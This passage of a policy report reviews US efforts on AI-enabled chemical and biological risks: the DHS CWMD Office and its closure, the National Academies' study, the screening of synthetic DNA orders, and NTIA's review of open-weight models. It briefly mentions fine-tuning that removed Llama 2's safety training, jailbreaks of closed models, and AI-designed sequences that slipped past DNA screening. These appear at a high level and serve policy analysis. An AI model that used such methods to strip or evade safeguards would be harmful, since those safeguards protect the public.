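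RAND's *James Smith — Publications* dates the study to 2025, too late to inform the report that the president received in April 2024. RAND's description does not name a sponsor, so the idea that DHS paid for the work is only a guess based on the shared subject and the mention of the order. The same list includes a second 2025 study, on the risks of biological training data, so researchers outside the government were still working on the problem behind the office's advice on sensitive data.

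### Did the warning hold up?

The evidence from early 2024 supports Callahan's "not yet". In a RAND exercise described in RAND's *Policy Currents* (2024), teams of experts played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a large language model. The models produced some troubling material, often similar to what was already online, but could not give real help with an attack. The comparison with internet-only teams is valuable because it measures what a model adds. The results apply only to the models of that time.

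By mid-2025, developers were less confident. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against CBRN misuse. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July, also without definitive evidence. Both companies were judging their own products, but safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, so it is hard to dismiss the decisions as publicity.

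The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, reported in December 2025 that the best ones had become better than human experts at helping to solve problems in laboratory experiments. This bears on the barrier that Callahan and Ali had relied on, because many specialists think that making a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and struggle to put into words. A model that gives good advice when an experiment goes wrong may replace some of that skill.

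The same month, Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that current models already raise the risk. They added that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. Their case rests partly on historical examples, and they did not measure how much current models would help an attacker today. Someone who thinks biology demands more hands-on skill than those examples did could accept the paper's facts and still doubt its conclusion.

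This evidence supports the office's forecast about information and advice. It is weaker on whether more people could complete a weapon. Nobody can ethically test that from start to finish, and developers' decisions and expert comparisons fall well short of such a test.

Researchers also still emphasize opportunities, as the office did. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) drew on five workshops with experts for *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* and concluded that AI could improve detection and crisis response but also enable more sophisticated weapons.

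Practical protection has developed more slowly than the warnings. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had done significant work evaluating models for biological risks but much less on usable steps to reduce them, and selected seven strategies for development. Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues (2026) reported in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* that a workshop run by RAND and the organisation Helena was still drafting preliminary plans of this kind in 2026. The CWMD Office had published its own list in 2024.

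### The closure of the CWMD Office

The office had been in danger before. The first Trump administration created it in 2018 by merging two offices, and its legal authorization came up for renewal in 2023. Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. Congress extended the authorization, but Callahan's staff were working on the AI report while facing termination. She later pointed to the report as proof of the office's value.

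The office came under threat again in 2025, when Talking Points Memo reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, was about to shut it. It had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. Callahan, who had left government by then, objected in The Hill in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. She argued that the office cost less than 1% of the DHS budget and that cities hosting the World Cup and the Olympics would need its help, and she mentioned its study of AI in one sentence.

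The administration needed approval from Congress to dismantle the office. Since 2007, the yearly spending laws for DHS have barred the department from using their funds to reorganize itself under its general statutory power without that approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) reports that the administration asked for an exception allowing "the complete dismantling" of the office. A bill to extend the office's authorization went to a House committee in February 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7512 (119th)* (2026), but the spending law was enacted first.

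Trump signed that law on 30 April 2026. Section 513 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–86* (2026) kept the general ban but exempted the transfer of the assistant secretary's functions, and any other functions of the office, to other parts of DHS. It also let the secretary move money that earlier laws had given to the office. The section permits transfers that follow a table in the explanatory statement accompanying the law, and another section gives that statement legal effect for the allocation of funds. Congress therefore authorized the office's break-up and directed where its programmes should go, although the text does not contain the words "close" or "abolish".

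The Senate Appropriations Committee's statement, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, also puts about $37.7 million for radiation detection equipment in the customs agency's purchasing account.

Coyle (2026) wrote in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a blog post on chemical security dated 19 May, that the office no longer existed. Its training staff had moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and a civil-service coordinator would replace the assistant secretary. Coyle thought some of the moves were sensible, since customs officers use the radiation scanners, but expected the subject to lose influence within DHS. He also noted that the statute creating the office still provided for an assistant secretary, and urged Congress to rewrite it.

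Coyle's account of the transfers covers detection equipment and training but not the office's work on AI, which had no equipment or budget line of its own to follow. In 2024 DHS had promised that the office would build AI into its threat assessments and purchasing. Detection still had support within DHS. In September 2026 the department's Science and Technology Directorate was planning "large investments" in monitoring for biological threats, including new test sites and internal posts to lead the work, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*. Officials there said emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents, Graham (2026) reported in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*.

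### What became of each recommendation

None of the office's recommendations can be labeled *continued*. The AI Action Plan, in which Trump's advisers dealt with several of the same dangers, is the best evidence for choosing among the other labels.

| Recommendation | Label | Position in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release of code and weights | Lapsed | Leaves release decisions to developers and encourages open-weight models |
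| Protection of weights from theft | Restated | Agencies should help developers guard against hackers and insider threats |
| Customer checks | Restated for DNA orders, lapsed for AI tools | Federally funded laboratories should use DNA suppliers that verify their customers |
| Safe-harbor reporting | Lapsed | Encourages sharing of information on AI vulnerabilities, with no protection from prosecution |
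| Exclusion of sensitive data from training | Lapsed | No equivalent |
| Thresholds for dangerous answers | Restated in part | National security evaluations of models, with no thresholds |
| Outside testing before release | Restated | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre should evaluate leading models with their developers |

Staged release comes closest to being reversed, but it is better described as lapsed, because Trump's advisers left companies free to release models in stages.

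The CWMD Office and Trump's advisers both supported testing AI models, but they gave the government different roles. The office wanted companies and third parties to run the tests, with the government supplying the standards, while the advisers' plan gave a federal centre a direct part in evaluating the models. The similarity is not proof that the office influenced the plan, because the companies had already promised the Biden White House outside testing in 2023, before the office began its work.

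Staging releases and excluding sensitive data would both have restricted what developers and scientists could publish, and safe-harbor reporting probably needed a new law. Protecting model weights and testing models would have required less of the government's critics in industry, because the companies had already agreed to do both.

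## The National Academies biosecurity study and the screening of synthetic DNA orders

The part of Biden's 2023 order that asked Homeland Security to report on weapons risks also called for an outside scientific study of biosecurity and for checks on who buys synthetic DNA. The study was published on its own schedule after the order was revoked. The checks stalled for a year and a half and then returned in a stricter form under Trump.

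### A study that outlived its order

Section 4.4(a)(ii) told the Defense Department to contract with the National Academies for a study of how AI affects biological risks and of the dangers of training models on the government's own biological data. The Secretary of Defense could add other concerns about AI and synthetic biology, according to the text in the Federal Register.

The contract, W911NF-23-D-0002, was with the Army Research Office, which funds science for the military. The National Academy of Sciences also contributed support. In the Pentagon's numbering system, "23" means fiscal year 2023, which ended a month before Biden signed the order, and "D" means an indefinite-delivery contract, under which a department orders work as it needs it. So the department probably ordered the study under an existing agreement.

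Once the department had placed that order, the Academies were bound by contract to deliver the study, and revoking the executive order did not end that obligation. Officials could still have decided to stop the work, since the government can normally end its contracts for its own convenience. The Academies are also a private body with their own press. They published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, less than two months after the revocation, and its preface still traced the study to Biden's order.

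Biden had named five recipients for the study: the Secretary of Defense, the national security adviser, the directors of the White House offices for science and for pandemic preparedness, and the chair of the council of agencies' chief data officers. The revocation ended the instruction to send it to them, but this made little practical difference because anyone could read the published version.

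### What the committee examined

Twelve experts wrote the report. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and Lynda Stuart of the Institute for Protein Design in Seattle chaired the committee, which also included members from Microsoft and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The committee reviewed the literature and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. The speakers included John Jumper and David Baker, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational work on proteins. Nine outside experts then reviewed the draft.

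The National Academies committee concentrated on what AI tools trained on biological data could do. It saw no classified information and did not attempt a threat assessment or consider who might want to misuse the tools. It excluded general chatbots, which the CWMD Office had covered, but did consider how they might one day serve as assistants for operating the biological tools.

The study's central measure was "capability uplift", meaning what AI adds to what a person could already do. To assess it, the committee went through the usual cycle of work in synthetic biology, in which researchers design, build, test and learn from the results. AI helped most with ideas and design, and somewhat with learning from data. Building and testing still required laboratory work.

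### What the tools could and could not do

The committee's answer depended on the complexity of what was being designed. Existing tools could design toxins, which are comparatively simple molecules, and some of these designs might get past the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. The committee expected any resulting harm to be local, because toxins do not spread from person to person.

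Making an existing pathogen more harmful was much harder. Some tools might predict particular features related to virulence, but the data were limited, and a pathogen's behaviour depends on many interacting parts that models handled badly.

No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do it. The committee still ranked such a tool as the most serious possible development, because a new virus could cause an epidemic.

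Alexander Titus, a committee member, wrote on The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as public debate suggested.

### The recommendations

Three of the National Academies committee's seven recommendations concern defence against biological threats. The committee said agencies should keep funding research on infectious diseases, build networks to detect outbreaks, and pay for AI-assisted work on vaccines and treatments. It also wanted a partnership of government and industry, modelled on the Covid vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed, that could supply AI tools and computing power in an emergency.

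The committee proposed an "if-then" strategy that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute would run. Officials would decide in advance which developments should worry them and how to respond to each. If researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, for example, officials would test whether models could predict or design virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, they would assess the risk of biological weapons. The committee chose data as the main warning sign because a model needs large, good datasets to learn a new skill.

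In three recommendations about biological data, the committee wanted the government to treat biological databases as "strategic assets", improve them and make training data public. The CWMD Office, by contrast, had wanted criteria for withholding some of the same kind of data. Nobody can recall a public dataset, so a warning system that responds only after the data exist may be too late. The committee reasoned that vaccine researchers need these data too, and that the tools were still too limited to justify broad restrictions. That was a defensible trade-off in early 2025, but it relies on somebody running the warning system.

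The AI Action Plan, written by Trump's advisers, matches the Academies' advice on data by calling for large, high-quality scientific datasets for AI. The idea was common enough that the advisers may not have taken it from the Academies. The plan also assigns a federal centre to test advanced models for national security risks. It does not provide for monitoring datasets, so that half of the if-then strategy has lapsed.

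### How the judgments have aged

Within months, research supported the committee's judgment about toxins. In October 2025 a team from Microsoft, several DNA manufacturers and other organizations showed that AI-assisted protein design could get past some screening tools (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The team then helped write a software patch, after which the tools flagged 97% of the malicious orders. The committee had asked for this kind of research on screening.

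The committee's statement about viruses has held up less well. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites a September 2025 paper in which researchers used language models trained on genomes to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Bacteriophages are far simpler than the viruses that cause pandemics, and the result does not show that anyone can design a human virus. But it came six months after the committee wrote that no tool could design a virus, and it is close to meeting one of the committee's "if" conditions.

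The committee's decision to leave out chatbots looks the most dated. In its spring 2026 survey, the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) described progress in biological AI tools as "steady, incremental" but found that AI coding agents had lowered the barriers to computational biology. A general model that can operate specialized software is harder to separate from the biological tools the committee studied. Greg McKelvey of RAND, one of the study's nine reviewers, later co-wrote the December 2025 paper arguing that general models already increase the risk of biological weapons.

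According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated that November, someone still has to physically make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. This is why so much policy focuses on the companies that make DNA.

### Why screen DNA orders?

Synthetic nucleic acids are DNA or RNA that a machine builds from a written sequence. Their length is measured in nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Laboratories usually order them online from suppliers, though some now have benchtop synthesizers that make them on site. Either way, a digital design becomes a physical substance, and at that point someone can check what it is and who wants it.

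Suppliers had been screening orders voluntarily for years. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a small fragment of smallpox DNA. Five large manufacturers agreed on a common screening protocol in 2009, and the US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The revised guidance, the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), came out less than three weeks before Biden signed his order.

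Biden's main addition, in section 4.4(b), was to tie federal research funds to the use of responsible suppliers, as a government advisory board had proposed in 2006. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a screening framework. Agencies that fund life sciences research then had another 180 days to make their grants conditional on it. NIST would work with industry on technical standards, and Homeland Security would develop ways to stress-test the screening and report on the results every year.

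### The 2024 framework, step by step

OSTP released the OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024 and revised it that September. A supplier that wanted to qualify had to do the following:

1. State publicly, or on request, that it followed the framework.
2. Compare each order with "sequences of concern", at first those found in pathogens and toxins already under federal control.
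3. Verify that a customer had a legitimate purpose if the order contained such a sequence, or if the customer was buying a benchtop synthesizer.
4. Report orders that looked illegitimate.
5. Keep records for at least three years and protect them from hackers.

The April version counted any sequence unique to a controlled pathogen as a sequence of concern. After complaints from industry and researchers, OSTP narrowed the definition in September to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), which wrote a guide for suppliers, noted that suppliers could also exempt sequences that posed no known risk.

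The framework required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers had no direct duty to follow it, but those that didn't would lose these customers.

Under OSTP's schedule, suppliers would check stretches of 200 nucleotides from 26 April 2025 and stretches of 50 from 13 October 2026. From the later date, they would also look for customers splitting a dangerous sequence across several orders and begin screening for harmful sequences from organisms outside the official lists.

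Verification was the weak point because suppliers vouched for themselves, and neither NIST nor Homeland Security had finished its testing materials when Trump revoked the 2023 order. NIST's programme page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, was current as of August 2026, so this part of Biden's instructions has continued.

### The May 2025 order and the missed deadline

The framework remained in place after the 2023 order was revoked, and its first date, 26 April 2025, was not postponed. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the framework and strengthen its enforcement. It also called for a strategy, due in November, to extend screening to research without federal funding.

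The AI Action Plan came out on 23 July, eleven days before the deadline. In it, Trump's advisers recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. They wanted enforcement instead of suppliers' own assurances, and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

The government issued neither a new framework by the end of August nor a strategy by the end of November. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues at RAND described the result as a gap in American screening policy. They read the May 2025 order as having rescinded the 2024 framework, and some researchers they spoke to no longer knew whether the health department's 2023 guidance still applied. In September 2026, the department still stated on its page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that agencies would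 revise or replace the framework.

Another product of the May 2025 order appeared first, a July 2026 White House policy on high-risk life sciences research, including dangerous gain-of-function work, which makes pathogens more harmful. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy covers plans to create such a pathogen from a computer design, but it generally does not cover purely computational research unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. Like the Academies' committee, Trump's officials therefore distinguished between a design and its physical production.

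### The replacement

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so full enforcement is due in October 2027.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Researchers with federal life sciences funding | The same, including subrecipients |
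| Who vouches for the screening | The supplier | NIST, which verifies and tests screening services |
| List of approved suppliers | None kept by the government | Public list kept by the health department |
| Length screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Supplier checks the buyer | Machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |
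| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |

NTI points out that the policy links compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and that violators can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Research offices will have to learn which suppliers qualify, and the CITI Program, a research-training organization, advises them in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* to start before the deadlines.

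The funding condition has therefore continued, since Trump's order named the framework it was revising and his officials kept its central mechanism. Because of the interruption, screening at 50 nucleotides will begin about a year later than Biden's officials had planned, and the funding condition, first due in April 2025, will be fully in force two and a half years after that date.

Specialists mostly welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that a buyer could still split an order into shorter pieces and buy them from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who had sat on the Academies' committee, noted that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new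 ones.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have been trying to require screening by law since before Biden's order. In July 2023 Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) describes as the first proposal for mandatory standards. In April 2024 five Republicans and five Democrats wrote to the White House in support of mandatory screening. A narrower 2025 bill concerned standards at NIST.

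The most ambitious Senate bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who want sequences of concern. The Commerce Department would keep the list of those sequences. The House has a bipartisan counterpart, H.R. 10197.

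Industry support for mandatory screening is unusually strong. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to FAI (2026), a think tank that helped organize the letter. The signatories asked Congress to act that session. Congress had passed neither bill by mid-November, and NTI was aiming for early in the next Congress.

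### A condition on grants or a duty on every supplier?

Everyone in this debate supports screening, but they disagree about whether the government should keep relying on its power as a customer or legally require all suppliers to screen orders.

The first argument for relying on funding is flexibility. Officials chose voluntary guidance in the late 2000s because they could update it as the science changed and did not need to create a new regulator. OSTP changed the definition of a sequence of concern in five months, which would be very fast for a change to a statute. The second argument is reach, since Epstein and colleagues expect that almost all companies would meet a standard set by the National Institutes of Health alone, because it pays for most federal life sciences research. Some scientists add that the danger is easy to overstate, since making a pathogen takes practical skill and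 there are other ways to obtain one.

If officials can quickly improve a rule, they can also quickly suspend it. ARI (2025) had warned of "policy whiplash between administrations", and this happened the following year. A law can still leave the technical details open to change. NTI proposes that Congress set the screening duty in law and have the Commerce Department write the rules and review them every two years.

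Supporters of a legal duty to screen orders point first to buyers who are not bound by federal grant conditions. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that sells only to private customers can skip screening and undercut competitors that pay for it, and a malicious buyer needs only one such supplier.

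An American law would still leave the regulation of foreign suppliers to other governments. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Mehta and Hopkins reply that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases, so any foreign company that wants their business would have to comply. The European Union is also considering a mandate, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, which would narrow the gaps but not close them.

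A stronger objection is that a duty to screen helps only if the screening works. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to supply disguised DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, and 12 of those companies belonged to the industry's screening consortium. The consortium called the test misleading, because the suppliers knew the orders came from well-known laboratories. Even allowing for that, the result is a reason to test screening independently rather than trust suppliers' assurances, whether a grant condition or a statute requires them.

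Mehta and Hopkins also argue that a mandate that arrives before anyone can measure how well screening works becomes paperwork, which favours large companies that can afford it. They think the measurements are now good enough. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) suggest, on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, that 90% of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. NIST would run such tests under the November policy. Endy doubts that NIST will have the money to do so on time, and the policy makes its duties subject to available funding.

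## The Commerce Department report on open-weight models

The CWMD Office recommended staged release of sensitive model weights, but open release was not its focus. Biden had assigned that subject to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, and had told it to consult the public first. In July 2024, the NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models closely but not restrict them for the time being.

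### Why open weights were a separate question

A developer that keeps its model's weights private lets people use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests. The developer can refuse a request, close an account, or withdraw the model. It gives up most of this control if it publishes the weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes the consequences.

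Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. This costs far less than building a model, and it can remove safeguards as easily as it adds skills. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 and kept its performance. People also jailbreak closed models, tricking them into giving forbidden answers, but the owners can screen requests and fix weaknesses.

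A developer also cannot recall a model after releasing it. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which users copy files directly from one another, so no single company could take it down.

People can run an open-weight model on their own computers. This lets a hospital use one without sending patients' records to an AI company, but it also prevents the developer from seeing when a criminal uses the model.

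Because developers lose control of open-weight models, outsiders can study and build on them. Academics without a model of their own can experiment on one, and auditors can check a company's safety claims by examining the model itself. Start-ups can adapt a model without paying for access or fearing that a supplier will cut them off.

The CWMD Office favoured staged and vetted access. A company can also publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, though NTIA noted that such licences are hard to enforce.

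### The public consultation

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024 and allowed 30 days for replies. It described the possible benefits of open-weight models at some length, from medical research to competition in markets that depend on AI, and warned that limiting access to a few organizations could hold back innovation.

The Commerce Department received 332 comments and held two public events. Meta, Microsoft, Google, Intel and OpenAI commented, as did companies whose business depends on open models, such as Hugging Face, which hosts them, and Stability AI, which makes them. The US Chamber of Commerce, civil liberties groups, academics, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also took part.

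Many commenters had a stake in NTIA's recommendations. Databricks, a data company that releases open models, told NTIA that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". OpenAI said that keeping its models closed had helped it disrupt hackers linked to foreign governments. NTIA noted, however, that the hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available.

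NTIA based its findings largely on these comments, together with published research. It did not test any models itself.

### How marginal risk works

Commenters who disagreed about policy mostly agreed that NTIA should ask how much danger open weights add, since people might be able to do the same harm just as easily without the model. NTIA called this added danger the *marginal risk* and applied the same idea to benefits. It counted a risk or benefit only if it passed three comparisons.

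1. Open weights must make a difference. If a closed model of the same kind poses the same danger, the danger is not marginal.
2. The danger must be greater than the danger from search engines, other existing technology, and AI models too small to meet the 2023 order's definition.
3. A future release must add something to the open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA applied this comparison mainly to proposals for restricting weights, since restrictions do little about models that people already have.

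The comparisons separate total risk from marginal risk. For example, suppose criminals in one country commit more successful online frauds each year as they get better tools.

| Tools available to the criminals | Successful frauds a year (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary software | 1,000 |
| These, plus closed AI models | 1,300 |
| These, plus the open-weight models already released | 1,400 |
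| These, plus one new open-weight model | 1,450 |

After the new release, there are 1,450 frauds a year. AI of every kind accounts for 450 of them, and open-weight models for 150. The new release adds 50, which is its marginal risk and the most that banning it could prevent, because the older models would remain in use. Someone who looked only at the total would greatly overestimate the effect of a ban.

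The method can miss risk that accumulates across releases. If officials compare each release only with the ones before it, they could approve ten models in a row that each add 50 frauds a year, for a total of 500, although no single release had looked dangerous. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it wrote that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one, and that the government should manage the risks of closed models too.

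### The risks and benefits

NTIA grouped the effects under four headings, and added a fifth for effects that nobody could yet foresee.

| Heading | Risks | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Cyber defence, safety research, outside audits |
| Geopolitics | Rival countries build on American models and so get around limits on chip exports | More use of American models abroad, closer ties with allies |
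| Society | Sexual images of children or of people who did not consent, political deepfakes, disinformation, discrimination | Research for the public good, cheaper tools for small firms and artists, tests for bias |
| Competition, innovation and research | An appearance of competition while a few firms still control the computing power | Lower costs for new firms, wider participation in research, less reliance on a few models |

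The strongest evidence of marginal risk concerned sexual images. NTIA found that open models had increased the danger compared with both closed models and older technology, because one person could now make large numbers of realistic images at little cost. But the models responsible were generally too small to fall within the report's scope or to be covered by a restriction that used the 2023 order's definition. NTIA read that definition's size threshold as 10 billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people had used to make sexual images of children, has 860 million.

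The evidence on weapons was thinner. NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN weapons than the internet did, though it made a partial exception for software that predicts protein shapes. Like Callahan, it doubted that lack of information was the main obstacle. It thought phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term hacking danger from open weights. It considered the overall marginal risk uncertain.

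In the geopolitical chapter, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. It therefore worried mainly that China and other rivals would build on American releases. The assumption of an American lead was out of date by 2026, when the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and American officials were worrying about Americans who used them.

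NTIA declined to say whether the risks of open models outweighed their benefits overall, or even within each category. It argued that models were changing too fast for anyone to extrapolate from the current ones.

### Monitor, evaluate, act

NTIA considered three options: restricting the release of model weights, monitoring the models and preparing to respond, or accepting openness and perhaps subsidizing it. It chose monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and said a ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to decide. In a summary issued with the report, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

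It described the monitoring as a repeating cycle.

To collect evidence, the government would encourage audits of advanced models and require them where the law allowed. It would do its own research, fund outside research, and keep a list of specific risks to watch. Officials would also set criteria for testing some powerful models before their weights became public.

To evaluate the evidence, officials would compare it with thresholds set in advance. They would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Once an open model with that ability is released, nobody can withdraw it from circulation, so restrictions work best before then.

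If a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could restrict access to some models. It could instead take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials, improving email filters, or strengthening the systems that attackers target.

NTIA wanted each risk on the list to have at least one indicator, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could describe a model, such as its ability to act on the outside world, or its place in society, such as how many people use it. The most useful kind was the *leading indicator*, which gives a warning before open models acquire a dangerous ability. Tests of closed models were the main example, because open models tended to catch up with closed ones within months or years.

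An appendix illustrates the procedure with the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. The two indicators are how much education a person would need to succeed with a model's help and how hard the materials are to obtain. In the grid below, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for particular classes of model, "materials" means restricting physical supplies, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models.

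| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
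| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

Restricting models is the only option in two of the grid's sixteen boxes, where the law already controls the materials tightly. In the other fourteen, officials would have an alternative or no reason to act. NTIA stressed that the grid was meant to show how a decision might work and did not propose real thresholds.

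### "Relatively little insight" into future models

NTIA admitted it could offer "relatively little insight" into future open-weight releases. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so their results give a baseline for judging the next model but cannot measure what it will add. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore appear only after someone has released a dangerous model.

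Monitoring closed models was meant to solve this problem, so it mattered a great deal how far open models lagged behind them. Commenters disagreed about the gap. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated it at about a year and a half, while Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in medical research, put it at six months to a year. Stability AI thought it was shrinking, since open models had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible.

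NTIA also distrusted the order's definition of which models to watch. Meta's Llama 3 8B had too few parameters to meet it, yet outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests. NTIA suggested that officials consider ten factors, including a model's training data, its measured abilities and how many people use it.

### Objections to waiting, and replies

The most serious objection is that a release is permanent. The government can later lift a restriction on a harmless model, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. On this view, uncertainty is a reason for caution, whereas NTIA treated it as a reason to hold off on restrictions.

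Supporters of openness reply that restrictions also do damage that is hard to reverse, because researchers lose the models they use to study safety and developers may move to countries with looser rules. They add that anyone can still download a model released in another country. NTIA accepted all of these points. They are strongest for ordinary crimes such as fraud, where a country can observe the harm and adjust, and weaker for a weapon that could kill thousands of people the first time someone used it. As an example of how quickly a developer's precautions can fail, the Johns Hopkins centre cited Evo, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Less than a month after its release, others had fine-tuned it on data from a family of viruses that infect people.

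The proposal relied on tests of closed models to give a warning before any harm, so critics would be wrong to object that the government would be waiting for somebody to get hurt. The software site GitHub told NTIA that the evidence then available did not support restrictions, which was a fair judgement for the models of mid-2024. It is harder to say whether officials could act on a warning in time. They would have to notice a new ability, agree on a response and put it into effect before the runway ended. NTIA took nine months to write its report, which was within its deadline but as long as some of the runways that commenters had estimated.

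The missing thresholds are harder to defend, because a promise to act when a threshold is crossed means little if nobody has the job of setting it. NTIA reasonably left the thresholds to specialists in each kind of risk, since telecommunications officials should not decide how much help with a pathogen is too much. But it addressed nearly all of its advice to the federal government as a whole, with no lead agency or deadline, and it acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

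NTIA also mentioned a legal dispute but did not try to resolve it. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, as some courts had held for software code. The question is still open. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections in case they are.

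### From monitoring to promotion

NTIA published its report less than six months before Trump revoked the 2023 order, so the Biden administration had little time to act on it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open models for much the same reasons as NTIA: start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, organizations can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need them for research. The plan also supported the National AI Research Resource, which NTIA had called a promising way to subsidize openness.

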